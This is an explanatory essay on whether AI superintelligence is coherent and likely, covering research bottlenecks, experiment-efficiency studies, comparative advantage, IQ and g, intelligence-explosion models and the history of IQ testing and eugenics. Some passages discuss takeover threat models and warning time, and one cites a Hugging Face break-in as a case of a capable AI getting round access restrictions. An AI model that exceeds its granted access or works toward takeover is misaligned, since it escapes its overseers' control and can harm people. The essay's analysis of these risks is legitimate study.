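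Readers of Noahpinion had a similar disagreement about planning and scheduling. One pointed out that finding perfect solutions to many such problems takes exponentially more computing power as the problems grow. Another replied that software routinely solves very large examples of a problem in this class. An airline can also save money by improving its timetable, even if the new one isn't perfect.

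### Bottleneck arithmetic

Pinker also objects that science depends on particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which produce data at their own pace. He concludes that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold."

If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

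1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. When thinking becomes instantaneous, f/s disappears and only 1/(1 − f) remains.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

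If thinking takes 30 per cent of a project's time, making it instantaneous rather than ten times faster saves only another 3 per cent of the original time. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years is an extreme case, because no amount of thinking can shorten that period.

But the formula assumes that the rest of the project stays the same. A more intelligent researcher might need fewer experiments, or find a way to replace a slow one with a simulation. If thinking became instantaneous and better planning also halved the other 70 per cent of the project's time, the project would go 2.9 times as fast as before, instead of 1.43 times. The bottleneck therefore matters less if better judgement can greatly reduce the need for experiments.

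### Getting more from each experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this for AI research in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight tasks like those AI laboratories work on, such as selecting training data for a language model. A person or an AI model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments. Every participant used the same agent, so programming skill could not explain the differences between them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single specialised chip, within a total of 120 hours.

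The main measure is a ratio of computing time. If the best human attempt needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. There were only three experts per task on average, so a larger group might have set a higher standard.

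Suppose a project spends 30 per cent of its time on thinking and 70 per cent on experiments. If thinking became instantaneous and the time spent on experiments fell by a factor of 2.3, the project would go about 3.3 times faster. It is unknown whether a gain of this size would carry over to other kinds of research. TasteVal's experiments are cheap and give quick, clear results, unlike most experiments in medicine or materials science.

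Of the 2026 findings on AI at work, this is probably the best evidence about intelligence itself, because it concerns the quality of decisions. Speed may still have contributed, since a model can think far more than a person between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though the uncertainty range was wide enough to include the possibility of no improvement. Separately, Opus 5.5 was cheaper, costing an average of $282 per attempt, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

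Newer models have mainly become quicker at reaching good results. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found that none contained a component new to the scientific literature. None of the human submissions did either; 92 per cent followed or combined existing methods, and the rest modified one.

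The models could also see a reliable score after each experiment, an advantage that researchers often lack. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the scoring method from Opus 5.0. Its efficiency relative to the experts, who had seen the scores, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

TasteVal does not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent agreement between human researchers. But the test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposal would have led to better research.

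Research on AI matters especially because better AI could speed up the development of still better AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Experience with computer chips gives some reason to doubt such predictions. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers, and a laboratory can add AI researchers much faster than human ones by running more copies.

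Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model of AI progress, but stressed that this was a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. If AI did all the research, progress in algorithms would become self-sustaining for most of the values economists consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, this would happen only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of the budget. A fairly small human bottleneck could therefore prevent the runaway growth that Thorstad doubts.

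### Mathematics and laboratory science

Mathematics has almost no such bottleneck, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent working without a break.

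The proof is strong evidence that AI can now do what the best mathematicians had not managed, but it doesn't show how able each agent was. Ten thousand copies could try many approaches at once and share what they learned. The number of agents probably isn't the whole explanation, because thousands of agents that couldn't follow the mathematics would have had little to share. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, some of the most important judgement came from people.

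For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Someone who saves seven hours in a 45-hour week does the same work about 1.18 times as fast. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said that it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck was moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

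The bottleneck formula predicts this when ideas become easier to produce but experiments do not become easier to run. However, the survey measures time saved, and a fast assistant can save a scientist time without being especially intelligent. People are also poor at estimating how much time a tool saves them, and Google, which sells AI, helped carry out the study.

### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate should be about power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that people today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. This added power comes from knowledge and tools, including AI. They say modern humans are already "superintelligent" by the standards of people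 without technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but they deny that this must give AI more power, because people can limit what AI systems control, for example by auditing them and restricting their access. They also expect a person using AI to do about as well as an AI alone in most kinds of work. They expect few exceptions like chess, where a person can hardly improve on a strong program's moves. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

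These predictions are useful because they could prove false. Mathematics may already be another exception. The distinction between intelligence and power still matters, because a brilliant adviser whom nobody listens to has little influence. But intelligence can also help someone gain power. An able person who starts with nothing can earn money, win allies or find an unlocked door. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that restricting a capable AI's access may not be enough to stop it from doing the same.

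The argument about speed has more evidence behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the historian Paul David, who found that electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and trained people differently. Similarly, AlphaZero needed only hours to learn chess, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes can kill people.

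Slow adoption also makes it hard to judge AI's ability from economic statistics. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Even if AI had made all that work instantaneous, the overall gain would have been at most 3.6 per cent, according to the formula for bottlenecks. People now use AI much more, yet the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), still called its productivity gains "debatable and not large". This is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but we can learn little from it about how intelligent the systems are or what they could do if people relied on them more.

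### Comparative advantage

Even if machines become better than people at every kind of work, people might still have useful things to do. In an economy, a weaker partner can help by doing work that the stronger one has no time for. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it depends on what each side gives up to do a task. This doesn't apply to chess, where a much weaker partner adds nothing. In the short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, for example, a master politely declines an amateur's offer to team up.

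Suppose an AI system and a person can both write reports and carry out inspections.

| | Reports per hour | Inspections per hour | Reports given up for each inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the person and the AI's owner trade two reports for one inspection, the person can spend an hour on two inspections and receive four reports, instead of writing one. The AI's owner gives up four reports for two inspections that would have taken the AI as long as writing 12 reports. Both sides gain, even though the AI is 60 times as fast at reports and five times as fast at inspections.

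But a gain from trade may not be enough to live on. The example assumes that the AI's time is scarce, but software is easy to copy. If anyone can rent another copy for $3 an hour, the AI's inspections cost 30 cents each. Nobody would pay a person more for the same inspection, so the person could earn at most 60 cents an hour. This limit falls as computing gets cheaper, even if the AI becomes no more intelligent. A shortage of chips or electricity would raise the limit.

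Working with people also takes time and resources. If the AI needs more than six minutes to check a person's inspection, it would be quicker to do the inspection itself. People also need food, housing and land, and machines may compete for the same land and energy. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

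Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new work, such as specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. The essay *AI is not normal technology* doubts that there will always be new jobs if AI can replace human intelligence and robots can do all physical work. Some jobs might survive because customers prefer a person or the law requires one. Other jobs may not need to survive, since people can also receive income from owning the machines or from taxes on the owners. When Noahpinion stressed the growing importance of machines, a reader replied that higher productivity does not determine who owns the machines or who gets the gains.

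Comparative advantage also assumes that each side must pay for what it wants from the other. People took forests from the chimpanzees that lived in them without paying. If an AI system could take land or energy in the same way, the system or its owners would have much less reason to trade with people for them.

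## Does research on human intelligence bear on machine superintelligence?

The psychologist Steven Pinker defends IQ research but rejects the idea of superintelligence. The writer Sarah Constantin asked how those two views fit together. *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes her question, Pinker's answer and Aaronson's reply.

### Can g be extrapolated?

Constantin reasoned from claims that Pinker accepts. The general factor, g, accounts for much of the difference between people on nearly every mental test, and it correlates with physical features such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. A number like that probably measures something real, and if so, it should still be meaningful well above the highest level yet seen in a human.

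A height of three metres makes sense, although nobody has ever been that tall, because the metre does not depend on how tall people are. IQ cannot be extended past the human range in this way because it depends on how people score. Engineers might instead extend whatever physical features cause high scores, but psychologists disagree about what causes g. If Katja Grace is right that harmful mutations cause large differences between people, repairing them might produce only a very healthy human brain. If larger or faster brains work better, improvement could continue past the human range. Constantin's conclusion may be true, but the existence of g does not establish it.

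Pinker answered that g is "completely irrelevant to AI". He said that g summarises differences between people within a narrow range, and exists only because their test scores correlate. He compared it to the overall rating that *Consumer Reports* gives a car. Cars with better engines may tend to have better suspension and sound systems too, but nobody could learn how an engine works from the rating, and imagining a car with an enormous rating would not help anyone build one. He added that if superintelligence just meant very high IQ scores, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when simple programs could recall far longer strings of digits than any person.

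The test-taking programs of the 1970s each did only one kind of test, so they were nowhere near superintelligence. In an exchange that Aaronson published, Pinker compared g to horsepower, a meaningful quantity that does not explain how cars move. He is right that g gives engineers no design to follow, but a car's horsepower rating also gives no reason to think that cars have reached their limit. Horsepower extends far beyond any horse, and a large ship's engine can produce more than 100,000. Engineers can use the unit this way because physics defines power as work done per unit of time, without mentioning horses. Intelligence has no equally good definition. Legg and Hutter tried to supply one, but their scores depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

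Pinker also objects directly to the idea of superintelligence, comparing it to "superpower", Superman's mixture of flight, X-ray vision and strength. Machines can fly and take X-rays, but each ability depends on a separate technology. He expected AI to develop similarly, as a series of better gadgets for particular jobs. This prediction has done badly so far, since developers now use the same general-purpose models for translation, programming and mathematics, although some jobs still need specialised systems.

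Aaronson replied by separating what is coherent from what is physically possible. Anyone could recognise a perpetual motion machine, so the idea is coherent, unlike that of a square circle, even though physics rules it out. Aaronson describes a superintelligence as a mind that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. People could recognise such a mind, and he thinks one can exist, because human brains evolved under tight limits. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, an adult has to carry the brain around and feed it, and our ancestors gained nothing from understanding advanced number theory. It would be surprising if such brains were close to the best that physics allows.

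These facts about biology are fairly secure. Anthropologists disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply does more to limit a baby's brain, but a computer faces neither limit. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large nuclear reactor generates about a billion, enough for 50 million brains. The argument gives good reason to think minds beyond the human range are possible, but it does not show how much a bigger machine would gain from its size, or how to build one. It also does not rely on g, since its evidence comes from anatomy and evolution.

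The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller takes a position between the two sides. He distinguishes g, which concerns only differences between people, from the general abilities that all humans share. He thinks AI researchers get confused when they treat g as a mental faculty that a machine could have more of. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defines intelligence in a way that is closer to the shared abilities. He considers an agent intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. Even the gut bacterium *E. coli* has a little of this intelligence, because it swims straight for longer when the glucose around it is increasing.

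If Miller is right, Pinker could be correct about g and superintelligence could still be possible. Pinker defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, which is very close to Russell's definition. Pinker concludes from this that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. For example, a basketball strategy may be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules. But a good coach can read both sets of rules and change the strategy. Human IQ scores cannot settle the central disagreement, which is whether one machine could adapt like this across most kinds of work.

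The political commentator Richard Hanania suggests another connection in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, where he recalls proposing to Pinker that debates about g have primed people to see intelligence as a single scale that runs across species and machines. This may explain why some people find superintelligence easy to believe in, but Pinker defends g without accepting such a scale. The explanation also has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

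### An ordinary, fuzzy concept

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence is enough for predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more intelligent successors. He is replying to critics, who sometimes say that these predictions treat intelligence as a perfect abstract essence. He compares intelligence to physical strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and so on. People use one word for these abilities because they usually go together. Tyson and the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger might each win some of the contests, but the word would still be useful even though neither was clearly stronger.

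Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, and one of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. Of two randomly chosen students, the one with the higher mathematics score also has the higher verbal score about 76 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for grip strength is 77 per cent, so by this standard intelligence is about as good a concept as strength.

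Alexander then imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger still, which would be a small "strength explosion". Humans have already done something similar with intelligence. People became clever enough to invent writing, which helped later generations learn more, and clever enough to add iodine to their diets, which raised IQs by preventing a deficiency that harms the brain. An AI that could design better computer chips would be another case. Alexander claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, and his examples establish that. The steroid example also shows that such a process can stop, because the steroids eventually run out.

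His essay combines evidence about people, animals and AI models. A correlation among students may not hold among machines, so the SAT figure is only an illustration. His evidence about machines is that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 at both mathematics and language. He also cites computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that giving a general learning method more computing power and data has worked better than programming expert knowledge by hand. This is good evidence about how to build AI, and it doesn't depend on human IQ tests.

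One critic replied to Alexander with an imaginary Football Quotient, an overall score for skills such as dribbling and shooting. It would be useful for comparing people, and might even predict who would be good at basketball. But if the test also had a written part, GPT-4 might score in the top 1 per cent on the rules of football and get zero on the pitch, while a trained monkey would do the reverse. The critic thinks human abilities correlate partly because almost everyone has working vision, long-term memory and language, any of which an AI system can lack. At the time, GPT-4 could pass a law exam but could not have represented a client over several meetings, because it had no lasting memory of them.

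This is a good reason not to assume that a machine with one human skill has the others, although developers can fill some of the gaps. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 had some of the vision and hearing that GPT-4 lacked. One can also reply to the critic that the argument for an intelligence explosion does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. A system with a mixture of skills could still improve itself if it had the ones needed for AI research.

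### The squirrel test

Yudkowsky wrote *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* about people who deny that anything could be much more intelligent than they are. Mr Humman, a weak chess player, believes he has reached the "top tier", where players have different strengths and nobody is truly better. He loses badly to a visiting master, Mr Assi, and blames luck. Another character, Tessa, explains that chess ratings do not require a mechanism for chess ability in each player's head. She says that if one player would make the better move in most positions, many small differences add up to a large and predictable advantage.

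The conversation then turns to AI. Humman says that intelligence is not a single line and that reality is more complicated, so no machine could be smarter than a human. Tessa asks whether he is smarter than a squirrel. An argument against superhuman intelligence proves too much, she says, if it would also show that humans are no smarter than squirrels. To apply her test, one replaces the machine with a human and the human with a squirrel:

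- Intelligence has many dimensions, and humans are better than machines on some of them. Therefore no machine can be smarter than a human.
- Intelligence has many dimensions, and squirrels are better than humans on some of them. Therefore no human can be smarter than a squirrel.

The two arguments have the same form, and almost everyone rejects the conclusion about squirrels. So intelligence having many dimensions does not by itself rule out superhuman machines. A committed pluralist could accept both conclusions and say that "smarter" has no meaning across species. But that would not reassure people much, because humans can cut down squirrels' trees even if it is meaningless to call humans smarter.

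A sceptic can pass the test by naming a relevant difference between humans and squirrels. Humman proposes language and abstract thought, which he believes are the last important abilities any mind can gain. He also appeals to Turing completeness, the ability to perform any computation given enough time and memory. Tessa replies that a vacuum-tube computer from 1945 would qualify too. One reader of the story defended a version of Humman's idea, suggesting that an average person with pen, paper and perhaps billions of years could match any intellectual achievement. This might be true in principle, but it matters little in practice. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 32,000 years to work through a trillion-parameter language model once, and the model repeats that work for every word or part of a word it writes.

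The test also does not affect many objections. Someone can think that superintelligence would cost too much, or that slow experiments would hold it back, without holding any odd view about squirrels.

Several readers complained that Humman is a caricature. One found him so comically unlikeable that he seemed like a straw man, and another asked who in Silicon Valley denies that people differ in intelligence. Others said they had met such arguments, including from professionals who cite comparative advantage as proof that people will always have work. The complaint is a fair criticism of the story, because informed sceptics rarely claim that humans are the most intelligent minds possible. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, is a better example of a modern sceptic. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling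 him "just plain incorrect". But LeCun does not deny that machines could surpass people. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* reports that he and his co-authors object to definitions of "general" intelligence that are limited to what humans can do.

### Would there be early warnings?

Some people who worry about AI think the idea of an "AI IQ" is dangerous in itself. Few people openly believe in it, but many draw graphs of AI progress with a capability axis that has no unit, and expect to see danger coming as the line rises past the level of a dog, a child and a programmer. Critics say that AI has no general factor and that its abilities arrive in an order nobody predicts. Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and language models wrote rhyming poems while still failing to count the letters in a word.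 If the critics are right, people can't rely on a general scale to know when to stop.

Language models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning correlate strongly, so the claim that AI has no general factor is wrong for these models on such tests. The critics are right that the order in which people acquire abilities is a poor guide to the order in which machines do.

One reply to these critics is that a strong general factor might make warnings rarer. People hope that an AI system will cause a limited, alarming incident before any system can do irreversible harm. Such a warning requires a system with some dangerous skills but not others. Suppose that taking over would require both hacking and persuasion, that half of all models are good enough at each, and that skill at both follows a bell curve. If the two skills are uncorrelated, half of the models have exactly one of them. At a correlation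 of 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found between benchmarks, only 24 per cent do.

But even with a perfect correlation, people would get some warning if serious hacking required less general capability than a takeover, because models would reach the hacking level first. With a gap of 30 points between the two levels on Epoch AI's index and progress of 15 points a year, people would have about two years to react; with a gap of five points, they would have four months. The length of the warning therefore depends on the strength of the general factor, the difficulty of the dangerous tasks and the speed of AI progress, none of which can be learned from human test scores.

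People also have to recognise a warning when it comes. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to avoid being replaced by AI. Five years earlier this would have sounded like science fiction, but when it happened, many people treated it as ordinary news.

### The same data, read two ways

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about AI comes from assumptions that researchers rarely state. Realists, who think intelligence is one capacity, and pluralists, who think it is many, can interpret the same result in opposite ways.

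| Result | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models do better on many tasks | Progress towards universal intelligence | Better pattern-matching on tasks that people chose |
| New abilities appear suddenly | Real jumps in reasoning | An effect of how researchers score the tests |
| Models fail at planning or physical common sense | Missing parts that engineers can add | A basic mismatch with human thinking |

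Scoring can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent. Its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent, so a test that accepts only perfect answers would show almost nothing and then a leap. The pluralists' explanation is correct in such a case, but the leap could still matter. Breaking into a computer may also require ten correct steps in a row, so steady improvement in the underlying skill could lead to a sudden rise in successful break-ins.

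Realists and pluralists also have different priorities. Realists tend to worry about a single system that surpasses people in every area, and they look for safety methods that would work for any AI. They favour international standards and rules based on a system's capabilities. Pluralists put more weight on harms in particular settings, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, and they favour separate rules for each use. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach because it sorts systems by how people use them. But the Act also has special rules for general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so it fits both approaches.

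These tendencies are not logically necessary. A pluralist could fear a machine that is superhuman only at hacking and designing weapons. A realist could think that superintelligence is centuries away and that biased software deserves attention first. Pinker is also an exception. He accepts g in humans, which Oldenburg and colleagues associate with realism, yet he thinks the real dangers of AI are as varied as the systems themselves and will each need their own remedies.

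### What the case for superintelligence requires

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) shows how to argue for an intelligence explosion without assuming that there is such a thing as intelligence. He replaces it with two specific abilities, G and H. G must be self-amplifying, so that a system with more of it can build systems with more still. Programming ability might be an example. People must also be able to build a machine with more G than they have, and more G must bring more of some other ability, H, that people care about, such as the ability to do science or make weapons. If all this is true and nothing interferes, G will grow from one generation of machines to the next, and H will grow with it.

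This argument depends on a correlation between G and H in the machines that people build. The correlation does not have to hold for every possible machine, only for one type that can keep improving. Showing that g is a statistical artefact in humans would therefore not refute the argument. But the argument would fail if programming skill in machines did not bring scientific skill with it, even if g is strong in humans.

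The most doubtful assumption in the argument for an intelligence explosion is that each gain in ability leads to a proportionate gain in the next generation of machines. If every generation were 10 per cent better than the last, the hundredth would be almost 14,000 times as good as the starting point. If the gains halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 per cent. Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom give too little support for the growth they assume. Studies of human intelligence can't provide that support, because no person has ever designed a mind more intelligent than their own. The assumption can't even be stated in terms of IQ, because IQ has no true zero and so percentage gains in it are meaningless.

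The choice of scale can also make the same progress look explosive or steady. If successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a measure of ability, the logarithm of that measure rises by the same amount each time. Chalmers therefore asks for a measure that fits people's intuitive judgements of intelligence, which brings back some of the vagueness he wanted to avoid.

Many recent models of AI progress avoid this problem by measuring something else. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that they often track how efficiently AI uses computing power. If a system learns to do the same research with half the computing, its owner can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Efficiency has a clear unit and a true zero. The models typically assume that efficiency, A, grows at the rate

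dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>,

where k is a constant and r describes how strongly past progress speeds up further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date, which nobody expects to happen literally but which could describe a period of extremely fast progress.

Ord points out that this would be an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because it produces more researchers of the same quality. The result may be a lower limit, since the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. He adds that growth can approach infinity by a definite date only if the time needed to produce each generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation took six months, the result would still be finite at every date, even with a tenfold improvement each time. The time each generation takes depends on chips, training and experiments, which psychologists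 don't study.

Research on human intelligence is useful for designing AI tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sees an advantage in defining human-level AI by psychologists' list of ten broad abilities. The list is fixed in advance, so a developer cannot pass by choosing only the tests that suit its system. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) borrows another idea from psychology, that an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs the whole person. It therefore examines ways of combining the scores that give less credit to uneven systems. GPT-5's total is 57 out of 100, but multiplying its ten scores together and taking the tenth root gives zero, because it scored zero for storing long-term memories.

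This penalty makes sense for a machine meant to replace an employee. It would be a mistake to use it as a measure of danger, because a system that cannot form long-term memories may still be able to break into a computer network.

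## History and surveys: why intelligence research is politically sensitive

Intelligence research was tied to plans for controlling human breeding before anyone had a working intelligence test. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton traced the families of judges, scientists and other eminent men, and found that they had far more eminent relatives than chance would produce. He attributed this to heredity, although such families also passed on money, education and contacts. In 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for improving humanity by influencing who has children.

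In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon published the first useful intelligence test, a series of short tasks arranged by difficulty, to identify children who needed special teaching. Binet rejected the "brutal pessimism" of people who thought a child's intelligence could never increase, and designed exercises to improve pupils' attention and memory.

### From classrooms to sterilisation laws

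The psychologist Henry Goddard brought Binet's test to the United States in 1908 and treated low scores as a sign of an inherited condition. He coined the word "moron" for adults who scored at the level of children aged eight to twelve, and he thought such people should not have children. In 1913 his assistants tested small groups of immigrants at Ellis Island and classified about 80 per cent of them as feeble-minded. Many of them had just crossed the Atlantic in the cheapest berths and spoke no English. Lewis Terman, whose 1916 revision of the test popularized the term IQ, also hoped that testing would reduce the number of children born to low scorers.

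Indiana had passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, so the tests did not start the movement, but they gave officials a number to cite. In the 1920s Virginia chose an 18-year-old, Carrie Buck, as the test case for its own law. Officials said she had a mental age of nine and her mother had a mental age under eight. A social worker thought Buck's seven-month-old baby, whose age is approximate, did not look quite normal. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough."

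Buck had made normal progress at school until her foster parents took her out to do housework. She said she became pregnant when a relative of theirs raped her. Her daughter made the school honour roll before dying at the age of eight. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 under a 1933 law that resembled an American model statute.

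### Jensen, Gould and *The Bell Curve*

Eugenics lost most of its public support after the Second World War. The modern dispute began in 1969, when Arthur Jensen asked in the *Harvard Educational Review* how far schooling could raise IQ. He argued that programmes for poor children had produced no lasting gains and that genes accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance in IQ. He also thought it reasonable to suspect that genes contributed to the average difference between Black and white Americans. Students disrupted his classes, and he received threats.

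Some of Jensen's evidence was unsound. He had relied partly on the British psychologist Cyril Burt's studies of identical twins raised apart. In 1974 Leon Kamin pointed out that Burt had reported the same correlation, 0.771, even as his sample grew from 21 pairs to 53. Psychologists no longer rely on Burt's data, but later studies of twins and adopted children also found that genes contribute substantially to differences between individuals.

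Besides objecting to g, Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that prejudice had repeatedly distorted the measurement of human ability. One of his main examples was Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century physician who compared the skulls of different peoples. Gould thought Morton had unconsciously biased his figures. In 2011 Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured about half of the skulls and found Morton's measurements largely accurate, though some scholars still defend parts of Gould's analysis.

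*The Bell Curve* (1994), by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, used a survey of more than 12,000 young Americans to argue that IQ predicted poverty, unemployment and crime better than the parents' social position did. Herrnstein and Murray also argued that American society was becoming divided by intelligence. Critics replied that the book measured family background crudely, which would make IQ look more important. Most of the public argument was about race. Herrnstein and Murray thought it highly likely that both genes and environment contributed to the average IQ gap between Black and white Americans, though they did not estimate the shares. They also wanted to end welfare payments that, in their view, encouraged poor women to have children, which reminded many readers of eugenics.

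### Two statements of what psychologists know

Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist, thought that critics of *The Bell Curve* were misinforming the public. The *Wall Street Journal* turned down her proposal for an essay but offered to print a short statement signed by experts. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) set out 25 conclusions, including that intelligence is a very general capability, that tests measure it well, and that estimates of its heritability range from 0.4 to 0.8. The statement gave no definitive explanation for average differences between ethnic groups but left open that genes could be involved.

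Gottfredson sent the statement to 131 researchers, who had a few days to reply and could not revise it. Of the 100 who answered in time, 52 signed. Of the 48 who declined, seven said the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 did not know whether it did, and 30 had other reasons. Gottfredson later wrote that over a third of those who declined had shown reluctance to share their conclusions freely. Her table lists four who feared for their position or project, four who were uncomfortable with the association, and two who did not want to sign "at this time". These ten are over a third of the 27 who gave a reason, but only about a fifth of all who declined.

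Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association, refused to sign and counted only ten measurement experts among those who did. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, at least 20 signatories had received money from the Pioneer Fund, a foundation with roots in the eugenics movement. The list is good evidence that many established researchers held these views, but it can't show what share of the field agreed.

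The American Psychological Association appointed its own task force of 11 people with a wider range of views. Their unanimous report, *Intelligence* (1996), by Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, shared many of the earlier statement's conclusions about individuals, and three task force members had also signed that statement. The two documents differed more on the average gap between Black and white Americans, though both put its size at about 15 points.

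| Question | The 1994 statement | The 1996 report |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the gap? | No definitive answer; genes could be involved | No adequate explanation; the little direct evidence does not support a genetic one |
| Is it narrowing? | No persuasive evidence | Possibly, but not yet established |

In 2006 William Dickens and James Flynn estimated that Black Americans had gained four to seven IQ points on white Americans between 1972 and 2002. Jensen and the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton disputed the estimate.

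### Differences between individuals and between groups

A group's average score is weak evidence about any particular member. If two groups' averages differ by 15 points and both have the usual spread of scores, a randomly chosen member of the lower-scoring group will outscore a randomly chosen member of the other about one time in four. An employer or teacher can learn far more about someone's ability from that person's own results than from a group average.

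Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It applies only to that population and the conditions in which its members live. In a 1970 reply to Jensen, the geneticist Richard Lewontin imagined a farmer scattering genetically varied seed over two fields, one with rich soil and one that lacks key nutrients. Within each field the soil is uniform, so all the differences in height between plants are genetic and heritability is 100 per cent. Yet the difference in average height between the fields comes entirely from the soil.

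Lewontin's example shows that high heritability within groups does not make a gap between them genetic. Jensen's supporters reply that it may still make an environmental explanation less plausible. Neisser and colleagues put the heritability of IQ in adults at about 0.75, mostly from studies of white people. The environment would then account for a quarter of the variance, so one standard deviation of environmental influence equals 15 × √0.25, or 7.5 points. For environment alone to produce a 15-point gap, the two groups' average environments would have to differ by two standard deviations, which means a typical member of the lower-scoring group would have to grow up in worse conditions than about 98 per cent of the other group.

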